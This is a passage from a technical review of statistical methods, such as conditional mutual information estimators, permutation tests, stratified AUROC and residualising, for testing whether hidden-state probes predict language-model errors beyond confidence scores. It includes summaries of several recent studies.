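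Frenzel and Pompe extended the method to conditional mutual information in 2007. Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, sets out the steps. For each prediction, the radius is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour when E, X and C all count. The next step is to count the predictions inside this radius using C alone (k<sub>C</sub>), X and C (k<sub>XC</sub>), and E and C (k<sub>EC</sub>):

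$$\hat I(E;X\mid C) = \psi(k) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\psi(k_{C,i}) - \psi(k_{XC,i}) - \psi(k_{EC,i})\right]$$

### Adapting the formula to a binary E

Both formulas assume continuous variables, but E has only two values. Repeated values produce distances of zero, and *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), a study of interstellar gas clouds, warns that these can seriously bias nearest-neighbour estimates. Runge breaks ties by adding a little random noise. Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, instead include points exactly on the radius in their counts. If the radius is zero, they replace k with the number of tied points.

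The distance between an error and a correct prediction also affects the estimate. Suppose this distance is 1 and the features in X have a standard deviation of 1. With thousands of features, the nearest neighbour is always more than 1 away, so E has no effect on which predictions count as neighbours. The terms in the formula then cancel, and the estimate is exactly zero whatever the data. Setting the distance to infinity avoids this, because all k neighbours then have the same E. *Non-parametric Conditional Independence Testing for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Variables* (2023) includes a version of Mesner and Shalizi's estimator that uses distances of zero and infinity.

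With this choice, the formula compares two local error rates. Suppose the five errors nearest to a given error lie within a radius that contains eight predictions in total, for a local error rate of 62.5%. When distance is measured by confidence alone, the same radius contains 200 predictions, including 40 errors, for a rate of 20%. This prediction contributes 1.11 nats, close to the natural logarithm of 62.5/20. The estimate is the average contribution across predictions.

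### Why distances lose meaning in high dimensions

Suppose 1,000 predictions have independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, and the distance between two predictions is the largest difference in any one feature. With two features, a typical pair is about 1.5 apart, while a prediction's fifth-nearest neighbour is about 0.1 away. With 2,000 features, a typical pair is about 5 apart and the fifth-nearest neighbour is still more than 4 away, so neighbours are hardly more alike than two predictions picked at random.

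A large radius is especially harmful for conditional estimates. Two confidence scores on the same scale rarely differ by 4, so a radius of 4 includes nearly every prediction when distance is measured by confidence alone. The estimator then compares the local error rate with the overall error rate and no longer holds confidence fixed. Features that only repeat the confidence score could appear to add information.

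Real activations are correlated, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions. But *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) notes that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions in total. Runge's simulations had up to eight dimensions in the conditioning variable and one in each of the others. In error detection, by contrast, C usually has few dimensions and X has very many.

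### Neural estimators

In 2018, Belghazi and colleagues introduced MINE (mutual information neural estimation), which does not need distances. It uses the observed pairs of E and X and a second set of pairs made by shuffling, so that each X comes with the E of a random prediction. A neural network T, called the critic, assigns a number to every pair. Training makes the right-hand side of this inequality, known as the Donsker–Varadhan bound, as large as possible:

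$$I(E;X) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{observed}}\left[T(E,X)\right] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T(E,X)}\right]$$

The two sides are equal when T is the log of the ratio of a pair's frequency in the observed data to its frequency in the shuffled data, plus any constant. After training, the right-hand side is the estimate in nats.

The last term averages exponentials, so a few shuffled pairs with a large T can dominate it. MINE's estimates therefore have high variance, and with a finite sample they can exceed the true value. A flexible critic can also memorise the observed pairs.

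MINE estimates ordinary mutual information. Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan (2019), in *CCMI*, estimate the conditional kind with a classifier. It learns to tell observed rows from shuffled ones and gives each row a probability g of being observed. The odds g/(1 − g) estimate how much more common the row is in the observed data, so their log can replace the critic:

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{observed}} \ln\frac{g}{1-g} \;-\; \ln\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{shuffled}}\frac{g}{1-g}\right)$$

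Here n and m are the numbers of observed and shuffled rows. CCMI applies this formula twice and subtracts:

$$I(E;X\mid C) = I(E;\,X,C) - I(E;C)$$

In case B, the true values give 0.125 − 0.090 = 0.035 bits. Like a difference between two log losses, the result is not a bound and can be negative. It also depends on accurate probabilities, since an overconfident classifier distorts the odds.

When E is binary, all this is unnecessary. The best critic is the log of P(E|X)/P(E), which an ordinary error detector already provides. A detector's probabilities for "right" and "wrong" add up to 1, so the average of the exponentials is exactly 1. The difficult term is the log of that average, so it is zero and doesn't need to be estimated.

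### The limit on guaranteed lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos's limit of 2 ln N + 5 nats follows from reasoning similar to the birthday problem. If 1,000 draws contain no repeats, they may come from a distribution with very high entropy, but they may also come from a pool of a million equally likely items. That pool has an entropy of only 13.8 nats, or 2 ln 1,000, and 1,000 draws from it contain no repeats about 61% of the time.

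A method that guaranteed an entropy much higher than 13.8 nats whenever it received 1,000 distinct draws would often overstate the pool's entropy. The same limit applies to mutual information because a variable's mutual information with itself is its entropy.

A binary E carries at most 1 bit of information, which keeps error detection far below this limit and also makes direct classification attractive. Comparing two detectors' log losses on held-out data only requires averaging over predictions. If both detectors keep their probabilities between 1% and 99%, no single prediction can change the total difference by more than 6.6 bits, whereas one shuffled pair can dominate MINE's estimate.

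### Recent evidence

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested neural estimators on data where they knew the answer. They generated two sets of ten hidden variables that shared 4 bits of information, then used a random neural network to turn each set into 500 numbers. The estimators received only the 500-dimensional data. Their procedure uses InfoNCE, a relative of MINE that compares each observed pair with mismatched pairs from the same batch. It adds several safeguards:

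1. Stop training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, but report the estimate on the training data at that point.
2. Enlarge the critic's internal representation until the estimate stops rising.
3. Split the data into one to ten equal parts, estimate the information in each, and extrapolate the trend to an infinitely large sample. If the trend is not close to a straight line, report that the estimate is unreliable.

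The table compares the results with those of two other neural estimators. The true value is 4 bits.

| Method | 256 samples | 16,384 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Abdelaleem and colleagues | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
| GAN-DIME | 1.14 ± 0.15 | 3.51 ± 0.05 |
| Latent MI | 0.65 | 1.6 |

Kraskov and colleagues' estimator gave between 1 and 2.8 bits and did not converge on the true value. Two versions of MINDE, which trains diffusion models, gave 131 and 412 bits on the larger sample.

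The result with 256 samples is impressive, but it depends on the simple hidden structure. With 100 hidden variables instead of ten, the estimates recovered only part of the information, even from about 100,000 samples. Oddly, the larger sample gave the less accurate estimate, perhaps because errors in opposite directions cancelled in the smaller one.

Error detection is also harder because case B contains only 0.035 bits, less than a hundredth of the 4 bits in the experiment by Abdelaleem and colleagues. They derive a rough rule that the sample size needed to detect any information at all is proportional to K²/I, where K is the number of hidden dimensions and I is the information in bits. Without the constant factor, the rule gives 25 samples for their experiment and about 2,900 for 0.035 bits spread over ten dimensions. The rule assumes normally distributed hidden variables, so it is only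 a loose guide for a binary E. But an uncertainty of 0.2 bits would clearly be too large to measure a gain of 0.035 bits.

Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *MIST*, trained a network to predict mutual information directly from a dataset. They trained it on 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information, each with 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions. On new datasets with 300 to 500 samples, the network's mean squared error was 0.28 for types of distribution it had trained on, compared with 27 for Kraskov and colleagues' estimator. For types it had not trained on, the errors were 8.8 and 43, respectively.

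These improvements are large for true values that ranged from 0 to 40. But a mean squared error of 8.8 means a typical error of about 3, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1 bit. Gritsai and colleagues also say discrete data may be a weak point, and advise reducing high-dimensional data to fewer than 32 dimensions first.

In *NMINE*, Eerikinharju, Tuononen and Hautamäki (2026) compared two estimators of normalised mutual information (here, mutual information divided by the entropy of one variable), one based on MINE and the other a nearest-neighbour baseline. They used 5,000 samples of normally distributed data, with one to eight dimensions per variable, and repeated each test with ten random seeds.

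| Dimensions | Mean absolute error, nearest-neighbour | Mean absolute error, NMINE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.175 | 0.092 |

NMINE was more accurate at every size. But nearest-neighbour estimates of mutual information are usually very accurate in one dimension, so the baseline's large error there probably comes from the entropy it divides by. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method estimates mutual information better. Eight dimensions is also far fewer than a hidden state has.

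None of these experiments estimated conditional information or used a binary outcome. The methods in this section differ on both points:

| Method | What it estimates | Use with a binary E |
|---|---|---|
| Kraskov and colleagues | Mutual information | Needs adapting |
| Frenzel and Pompe | Conditional mutual information | Needs adapting |
| Mesner and Shalizi | Conditional mutual information | Yes |
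| MINE | Mutual information | Yes |
| CCMI | Conditional mutual information, by subtraction | Yes |
| Abdelaleem and colleagues | Mutual information | Untested |
| MIST | Mutual information | Untested |
| NMINE | Normalised mutual information | No, it assumes continuous variables |
| Log losses of two detectors | Conditional mutual information | Yes |

Any mutual information estimator can estimate conditional mutual information by subtracting one estimate from another, as CCMI does, but the difference is small and contains the errors of both estimates.

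### Shuffling X without breaking its link to confidence

An estimate above zero may be due to chance, so researchers need to know what estimates to expect when X adds nothing. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that nearest-neighbour estimators have no convenient formula for the distribution of these estimates. Researchers have to simulate it, usually by shuffling X and recomputing the estimate many times.

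Shuffling X across all predictions breaks its link with C as well as with E, and the worked example shows how misleading this can be. Take the number of errors among the 440 flagged predictions as the test statistic:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed errors among flagged predictions | 140 | 174 |
| Expected after shuffling flags across all predictions | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Expected after shuffling flags within each confidence level | 140 | 140 |

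In case A, the flag adds nothing to confidence, yet the observed count of 140 is 6.6 standard deviations above the count expected under the full shuffle. Shuffling within each confidence level gives an expected count of exactly 140. In case B, the observed count is 6.9 standard deviations above the within-level expectation, so the within-level test correctly detects that the flag adds information.

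*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why this works. Under the null hypothesis, X and E are independent among predictions with the same C, so every reassignment of X within that group is equally likely. The test is therefore exact if C has only a few levels, as in the ten-step confidence ratings that Kumaran and colleagues collected from Gemma.

Softmax probabilities almost never repeat, so Runge's local permutation test gives each prediction the X of one of its nearest neighbours in C, avoiding using any X twice where possible. It moves all the features of a prediction together, which preserves the relations among them. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets whose estimate is at least as large as the one from the original data.

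In simulations with 1,000 samples, choosing among 5 to 10 neighbours gave about the right false positive rate with little loss of power. A full shuffle made the simulated null values too low, which increased false positives. With one to three neighbours, the shuffled data stayed so similar to the original data that the test missed real effects.

### Drawing new features from a model

Candès, Fan, Janson and Lv (2018), in *Panning for Gold*, proposed the conditional randomisation test, which generates new features instead of moving existing ones:

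1. Model the distribution of X given C.
2. For each prediction, draw a new X from this model, using its C but not its E.
3. Recompute the test statistic, and repeat many times to obtain a p-value.

If the model of X given C is exactly right, the test controls false positives at any sample size and with any statistic, including the output of a neural network. Fitting the model of X given C requires no labels, so a team can use as many unlabelled predictions as it can generate.

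However, a realistic model of 2,000 activations is hard to build. If it misses part of the link between X and C, features that merely repeat confidence may appear to add information. One solution is to train a probe on separate data and freeze it, so the model only has to describe the probe's single score. The conditional permutation test (Berrett et al., 2020) also tends to be less sensitive to mistakes in the model, because it rearranges the observed values of X and uses the model only to decide which arrangements are more likely.

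A team can also keep X fixed and draw new values of E, as in the simulation described with the likelihood-ratio test. This is often easier because the distribution of a binary E given C is a single probability for each prediction.

### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters (2020), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, offer a faster test that needs no resampling when X is a single feature. It uses two regressions, one that predicts X from C and one that predicts E from C. For each prediction, multiply what the two regressions leave unexplained:

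$$R_i = \left(X_i - \hat X(C_i)\right)\left(E_i - \hat E(C_i)\right), \qquad T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar R}{s_R}$$

Here R̄ and s<sub>R</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the products. Under the null hypothesis, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, provided both regressions are accurate enough. A moderate error in one is acceptable if the other is very accurate, because the errors multiply. T is 0 in case A and 6.3 in case B.

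The test detects only effects that remain after averaging over C. In the earlier example of synergy, the flag's opposite effects cancel and T is zero. Testing the product of the flag and confidence as a second feature would detect the effect.

With many features, Shah and Peters compute T for each one and use the largest absolute value. A simple correction for testing 2,000 features raises the usual cutoff of 1.96 to about 4.2, so the test can miss a weak signal spread across many activations. Testing a single score from a separately trained probe avoids the need for this correction.

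### Why every test needs assumptions

Shah and Peters also proved that no test of conditional independence works for all continuous data. If a test keeps false positives at or below 5% for every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, it detects any real effect at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random.

A continuous C makes testing difficult because its later digits can carry hidden information. Suppose the last digits of a confidence score such as 0.8731946 determine both X and E. Once the exact score is known, X adds no information about E, so the null hypothesis holds. But if no score appears twice, nobody can work out the pattern from the data. X and E appear related among predictions with similar confidence, just as they would if X really added information. A test that never reports an effect in such cases therefore cannot detect real effects either.

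*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) proves a related limit that applies when exact repeats of C are rare, and shows that it can be avoided by assuming that the data change smoothly with C. If predictions with confidences of 0.873 and 0.874 have nearly the same error rate and distribution of X, swapping their features does little harm. The assumption is reasonable for most confidence scores, but the test cannot verify it. The randomisation test instead relies on its model of X given C, and the generalised covariance measure relies on its two regressions.

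### A recipe for 2,000 features and 1,000 labelled predictions

With this little data, it is better to train ordinary error detectors than to estimate the information in all 2,000 dimensions at once. One workable procedure is:

1. If unlabelled predictions are available, use them to compress X to perhaps 50 numbers, for example by principal component analysis. This step uses no labels, so it cannot leak the outcomes.
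2. Split the labelled predictions into two halves, keeping related examples together.
3. On one half, train a flexible confidence-only detector and a penalised probe that also receives X. Freeze both.
4. On the other half, sort the predictions by the confidence-only detector's error probability and divide them into groups of about ten.
5. Shuffle the probe scores within these groups 1,000 times. The test statistic is the sum, over all predictions, of the probe score times the difference between E and the confidence-only error probability. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that match or exceed the real value, divided by 1,001.
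6. Swap the halves and repeat. Double the smaller of the two p-values to allow for having tested twice.
7. Report the drop in held-out log loss and the gain in AUROC, with intervals, whatever the p-value. For both, compare the confidence-only detector with a combined one trained on the same half.

Step 4 needs only one number per prediction, even if C contains many scores, because under the null hypothesis, predictions with the same true error probability given C are equally likely to be wrong whatever their X. This shortcut depends on an accurate confidence-only detector. If several predictions share a question, step 5 must also account for their dependence, for instance by keeping one prediction per question in the test half.

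Two simulations can check the procedure before anyone relies on it. The first redraws E from the confidence-only detector, as above, and should give a p-value below 0.05 in no more than about 5% of runs. The second adds an artificial feature with the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

The second simulation is important because 500 test predictions give limited power. Even with ideal detectors, the standard error of the information estimate in case B would be about 0.014 bits, compared with a true value of 0.035. A probe trained on 500 examples, about 110 of them errors, will capture only part of the information in 2,000 features. If the procedure usually misses the artificial effect, a non-significant result on the real features is poor evidence that they add nothing, and the team needs more labelled predictions.

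## Stratifying, matching and residualising to control for confidence

A nested comparison controls for confidence by giving the confidence score to both detectors. Many studies instead compare only predictions with similar confidence, or subtract from X whatever confidence can predict and test the remainder. These simpler controls give results that are easy to explain, but each can fail to remove all the information from the confidence score, and what remains can look like information added by X.

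### AUROC within confidence bands

Stratification means sorting predictions into bands of similar confidence and computing the AUROC of X inside each band. Only pairs from the same band count, so X gets no credit for separating confident predictions from unconfident ones. In the worked example, each confidence level is a band:

| AUROC of the flag | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 0.626 | 0.725 |
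| High confidence only | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Low confidence only | 0.500 | 0.583 |
| Average of the two bands, weighted by pairs | 0.500 | 0.621 |

In case A, the flag predicts errors no better than chance once confidence is fixed. In case B, it still separates errors from correct predictions at both confidence levels.

The last row measures how well the flag breaks ties between predictions with equal confidence. This tie-breaking accounts for nearly all of the flag's incremental AUROC of 0.053.

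Janes and Pepe formalise this average for medical tests in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy*. Their covariate-adjusted ROC curve is a weighted average of the curves at each level of another variable, such as age. If each band's weight is its share of the errors, the average AUROC in case B is 0.606. Janes, Longton and Pepe distinguish this adjusted accuracy from incremental value in *Accommodating covariates in ROC analysis*. The 0.606 measures how well the flag works among predictions with equal confidence, and the 0.053 is the improvement from adding the flag to a detector that already uses confidence.

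Real confidence scores are continuous, so confidence still varies inside each band. Suppose confidence is perfectly calibrated and evenly spread within a band, and X is an exact copy of it. X adds nothing, yet its AUROC inside the band is above 0.5:

| Confidence band | AUROC of the copy |
|---|---|
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.722 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.534 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.565 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.675 |
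| 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.668 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.556 |

Narrowing the top band from 0.10 to 0.02 barely helps. The AUROC depends mainly on the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates in the band, and in both cases the error rate falls to zero. Bands of equal width in log odds work better than bands of equal width in probability. A band is too wide if the AUROC of the confidence score inside it is well above 0.5.

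Any effect of confidence that remains after controlling for it usually inflates the result for a feature that tracks confidence. Near-chance results, such as those Kalita and Singh found within their margin groups, are therefore more trustworthy than modest positive ones.

### Errors among unanimous answers

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) applied stratification to the most confident answers of three open language models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The models answered numerical questions about company filings from two benchmarks. FinQA supplied about 6,100 questions per model that need several steps of calculation, and TAT-QA supplied 1,138 shorter questions. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and counted the original answer as confident if all eight agreed with it to within 2%, allowing for differences of scale such as percentages and decimals. On FinQA, 15% to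 23% of these unanimous answers were wrong.

The hidden-state probe was a logistic regression on activations two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Its competitors were three token log-probability scores and P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Wang also trained a classifier on all four scores. All questions about one document stayed in the same fold. Among unanimous answers, the AUROCs were:

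| Benchmark and model | Wrong answers | Best single output score | Four scores combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3 | 1,137 | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| FinQA, Llama | 329 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| FinQA, Gemma | 861 | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3 | 74 | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.687 |
| TAT-QA, Llama | 44 | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.613 | 0.708 |
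| TAT-QA, Gemma | 72 | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.640 | 0.684 |

Across both benchmarks, the probe on the answer scored 0.68 to 0.77, against 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single output score. On FinQA, the probe led the combined scores by 0.11 to 0.16, and all three confidence intervals exclude zero. TAT-QA had too few wrong answers to establish a lead, and two of the three intervals for the lead over the best single score include zero.

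Every answer in this band has the same agreement score, so differences in that score can't explain the probe's lead. Eight resamples measure agreement only roughly, however, a problem the next section covers. The log-probabilities and P(True) still vary within the band, so the comparison with the combined scores matters. Wang seems to have trained the classifier that combines the scores on all answers. For Llama it did slightly worse than the best single score, so a classifier trained only on unanimous answers might narrow the gap.

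Subtracting Wang's AUROCs for all answers gives a nested comparison, in which adding the probe to the four output scores raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09 on FinQA and by 0.01 to 0.02 on TAT-QA. The four output scores don't include agreement among resamples, which takes eight extra generations but can be a strong signal. For Llama on FinQA, agreement alone reached an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.792 for the probe and output scores together. The evidence that hidden states add information beyond agreement therefore comes mainly from the unanimous band.

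The practical benefit varied by model. If reviewers check the most suspicious 20% of Qwen3's FinQA answers, they catch 45% of its errors using the probe and 38% using the combined scores. For Gemma the figures are 44% and 38%, but for Llama both are 38%. The probe also had to be trained for each task. Training on one benchmark and testing on the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and the transferred probe usually did worse than the output scores.

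### Placebo features

Researchers compute a placebo feature in the same way as X, but from a source that cannot contain the information they are looking for. Wang made one by giving a copy of Qwen3-8B random weights and training the same kind of probe on its activations. In a pilot with 800 FinQA questions, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.625. An untrained network cannot do financial calculations, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, and some kinds of question are harder than others.

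Shuffling the labels, which is the more common check, gave an AUROC of about 0.5 and so would have missed the problem. Wang therefore treats 0.63 as the reference level for a probe. The pilot covered only one model and did not isolate the unanimous answers, so the right reference level for the table above is unknown.

A stricter approach is to include the placebo probe's score in the baseline and test whether the real probe improves on it. The same idea works for attributions. If attributions from a randomly initialised model predict errors as well as those from the trained model, the latter reflect the input and provide little information about how the trained model processes it.

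The "probe before the answer" reads the last token of the prompt, so it can only use the question and the accompanying document. On FinQA it still scored 0.70 to 0.73. Also letting the probe read the answer raised the score by about 0.04 for Qwen3 and Gemma and 0.003 for Llama. Much of the probe's lead among confident answers could therefore come from recognising hard questions.

### Matched pairs

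In matching, each error is paired with a correct prediction of the same or nearly the same confidence. The AUROC is then the share of pairs in which X ranks the error as more suspicious, with ties counted as half. In case B, pairing each of the 220 errors with a random correct prediction in the same band gives an expected AUROC of 0.606, the same as the band average weighted by errors. In case A it gives 0.5.

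Matching discards data. In case B, it keeps only 60 of the 540 correct high-confidence predictions. *Confounds in neuroimaging* describes the same problem when researchers match men and women on physical strength. Few very strong or very weak people have a match, so the study loses both ends of the range.

The discarded examples can also differ from the rest. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) tested methods for predicting a person's sex from brain scans while controlling for brain size. Selecting a balanced subsample after data collection made the predictions look better than they were, because it tended to remove the people who were hardest to classify. Averaging over confidence bands avoids this bias because it keeps every prediction in any band that contains both errors and correct predictions.

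Janes and Pepe, in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, warn that matching "greatly complicates" the estimation of incremental value. In Case B, for example, confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 in the matched sample by design, while confidence and the flag together reach 0.63, so the apparent gain is 0.13, more than twice the true gain of 0.053. Matching is useful for checking whether X adds information, but the size of the gain has to be estimated from unmatched data.

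### Separating confidence from question difficulty

Two answers with the same confidence can come from questions of very different difficulty. If a language model is often wrong on long questions without becoming less confident, any feature that reflects length will add information beyond confidence. This information can help a reviewer find errors, but a team could get it from the question alone, and it would not show that an explanation reveals anything about how the model reached a particular answer.

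*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a single-author preprint by Jan Kirin (November 2026 version), tries to separate the two. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for every token. The main task uses generated logic questions, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to judge as true, false or unknown. Proof depth, the number of rules needed, directly measures difficulty. The model answered every question four times.

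In one test, the probe read the text up to the line where the model gives its final answer. The baseline used the text's length, its token log-probabilities and whether it reached the token limit. Kirin then added proof depth and prompt length to the baseline:

| Questions | Gain from hidden states | Gain with difficulty in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 680 | 0.111 | 0.106 (0.054 to 0.165) |
| 599 new ones | 0.095 | 0.032 (−0.031 to 0.098) |

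Controlling for difficulty barely changed the gain on one set but removed about two-thirds of it on the other. The same program generated both sets and the two intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. On the second set, the data are consistent with either no gain or a useful one.

Another weakness of this test is that the probe could have been checking a finished answer. In an audit of 510 of the questions, 56% of usable answers stated the correct conclusion before the final line.

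A separate test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded answers that had already reached a conclusion by then. Adding hidden states to the log-probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.243 on the 599 questions and by 0.153 on a further 1,164. On the larger set, adding six facts about the question to the baseline reduced the gain to 0.053, with an interval of −0.006 to 0.109. This baseline is stricter than any a real system could use, because one of the six facts was the correct option, which is unknown for a new question.

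Kirin also changed the combined detector between the comparisons with and without the question facts. The first version used principal component analysis to compress 24,576 hidden-state values together with a handful of baseline features. In one dataset, the baseline features kept only 0.011% of the weight, so the detector relied almost entirely on hidden states. Hidden states alone scored 0.683 on the larger set, so such a detector could hardly have improved on the 0.681 scored by the baseline with question facts. For the comparison with question facts, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and added the baseline features afterwards, and this combined detector scored 0.734.

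The strongest evidence that the signal includes more than difficulty comes from matching on the question. Kirin paired a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. The 48-token probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%). The log-probabilities and question features did so in 52%, so token confidence barely separated the pairs.

Much of this signal seems to reflect how early an answer states its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 available pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the rest. A simple classifier that used the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 75% on the held-out pairs, so reading the hidden states was unnecessary. On school mathematics problems and on another version of Ouro, the probe scored 53% and 57%, and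 both intervals include chance.

Matching on the question does not hold confidence fixed, but a conditional logistic regression can control for both. For each pair of answers to one question, exactly one of which is wrong, it models

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{answer 1 is wrong})}{P(\text{answer 2 is wrong})} = \beta_1(C_1-C_2)+\beta_2(X_1-X_2)$$

The difficulty of the question is the same for both answers, so it cancels. If β<sub>2</sub> is clearly different from zero, X helps distinguish answers to the same question after accounting for their difference in confidence. As before, the form chosen for C must be flexible enough.

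This approach only works for questions with both right and wrong answers, which were 130 of the 1,164 in Kirin's larger set. It can't be used for the errors Wang studied, because an answer that is wrong in all eight resamples has no correct answer to pair it with. For those errors, the baseline has to include question difficulty. The number of calculation steps in FinQA's reference solutions would be one measure, and the other two models' results would show which questions are generally hard.

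Kirin also looked at answers that agreed with every other usable answer to the same question. The probe had an AUROC of 0.69 among them, similar to Wang's result. But only 36 of these 1,855 answers were wrong, so ranking them well can do little to improve error prediction overall. Across all answers, adding the probe to a baseline with agreement, confidence and question features changed the AURC by only −0.0004, with an interval that includes zero.

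### Partial correlation

Partial correlation measures the relationship between X and E after subtracting the part of each that a linear regression on C predicts. For a single confidence score it is

$$r_{XE\cdot C} = \frac{r_{XE} - r_{XC}\,r_{EC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XC}^2)(1-r_{EC}^2)}}$$

where r<sub>XE</sub> is the ordinary correlation between X and E, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The flag's correlation with errors falls from 0.21 to 0 in case A, and from 0.38 to 0.22 in case B.

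The method gives the right result here because C has only two levels, and a straight line can fit any two points. With more levels, it can give the wrong result. In the earlier example with three confidence levels, the square of confidence has a partial correlation of −0.14 with errors, about 3.5 standard errors from zero, although it adds no information. The opposite failure occurs in the synergy example, where the flag adds information but has a partial correlation of zero.

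Wang reports that the probe score still correlated with correctness on FinQA, at 0.23 to 0.38, after linear adjustment for every confidence measure. This supports the stratified result but is weaker evidence, because some of the correlation may come from nonlinear relationships with confidence that a linear adjustment does not remove.

### Residualising the features

Residualising applies the same subtraction to a detector's inputs. Researchers regress each feature in X on C, then train the detector on the residuals (the parts the regression does not predict).

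Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used this method to control for prompt length. The model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 attempted 444 programming tasks and passed 40% of them on its first try. The probe read the 2,560 activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Over 50 random splits into training and test data, the average AUROCs were:

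| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.881 |
| Hidden states after removing prompt length | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

The regressions were linear, so the residuals may still contain information about length. But length is too weak a predictor to explain the result. A random forest, boosted trees and a small neural network all scored 0.657 or lower when predicting from length alone.

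However, the study does not control for confidence, and task difficulty could also explain its results. A probe that uses only the prompt may just be detecting hard tasks. The tasks are rated easy, medium or hard, so adding the rating to the baseline would be a simple first check.

The drop from 0.881 to 0.842 is not a reliable measure of the part of the signal due to length, nor is the gap between 0.842 and 0.657 a reliable measure of the gain over length. In case B, for example, the residualised flag has an AUROC of 0.687, which is lower than that of confidence alone (0.710), even though the flag adds information.

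### When residualising leaks confidence back in

Residualising can even create a false signal. In case A, the regression predicts a flag value of 0.2 at high confidence and 0.8 at low confidence. The residuals are

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Low confidence | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The residuals average zero at each confidence level, so they are uncorrelated with confidence. But each of their four values occurs at only one level, so a decision tree can recover the confidence level from the residual and reach an AUROC of 0.710. This matches the AUROC of confidence itself and exceeds the original flag's 0.626. Without a tree, ranking predictions directly by the residual still gives 0.559 instead of 0.5.

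Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage* that this happens with real data. In an extreme test, they predicted which bank customers would open a term deposit and treated the outcome itself as the variable to remove. After the removal, the AUROC of a small decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98, when it should have fallen sharply. The adjusted features were still almost perfectly correlated with the originals. With shuffled features, which contained no real information, the AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.99.

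Weaker confounds can leak too. Hamdan and colleagues simulated confounds with correlations of 0.2 to 0.8 with the outcome. They found signs of leakage in five of ten datasets when they used a random forest, but not when they used logistic regression in their main tests.

A rise in performance after residualising is a warning sign of leakage. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* found a small rise after removing the effects of sex, age and education, and attributed it to leakage. Such a rise can also be genuine, because removing irrelevant variation sometimes makes a real signal easier to find.

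To tell the two apart, Hamdan and colleagues shuffle the features before residualising them. In one of their simulations, shuffling within each level of the confound revealed a leak that an ordinary shuffle did not. For error detection, this means shuffling X among predictions with similar confidence and then repeating the whole analysis. The shuffled features cannot add information beyond confidence, so if their residuals predict errors better than chance, confidence has leaked or the regression failed to remove it.

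The regressions also have to be fitted on the training folds only. In the study of sex and brain size, residualising the whole dataset biased predictive performance downwards, in some realistic cases to significantly below chance. Refitting the regressions in every fold removed this bias. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* likewise found that refitting gave estimates closer to performance on new data. Di Cicco followed this practice, but it does not prevent the leakage in case A, which occurs even when the regression coefficients are exactly right.

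A simpler solution is to give both detectors the confidence score. Leaked confidence then adds nothing, because the baseline already contains it. For an unpenalised logistic regression with the same terms for C, residualising is also unnecessary, because C with the residuals of X gives exactly the same predictions as C with X.

### Dividing explained variance among predictors

Wang, Di Cicco and Kirin all tested hidden states, which are not explanations shown to people. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing explanation features because it used attributions, but these were attributions to units inside the network rather than to words a user could see.

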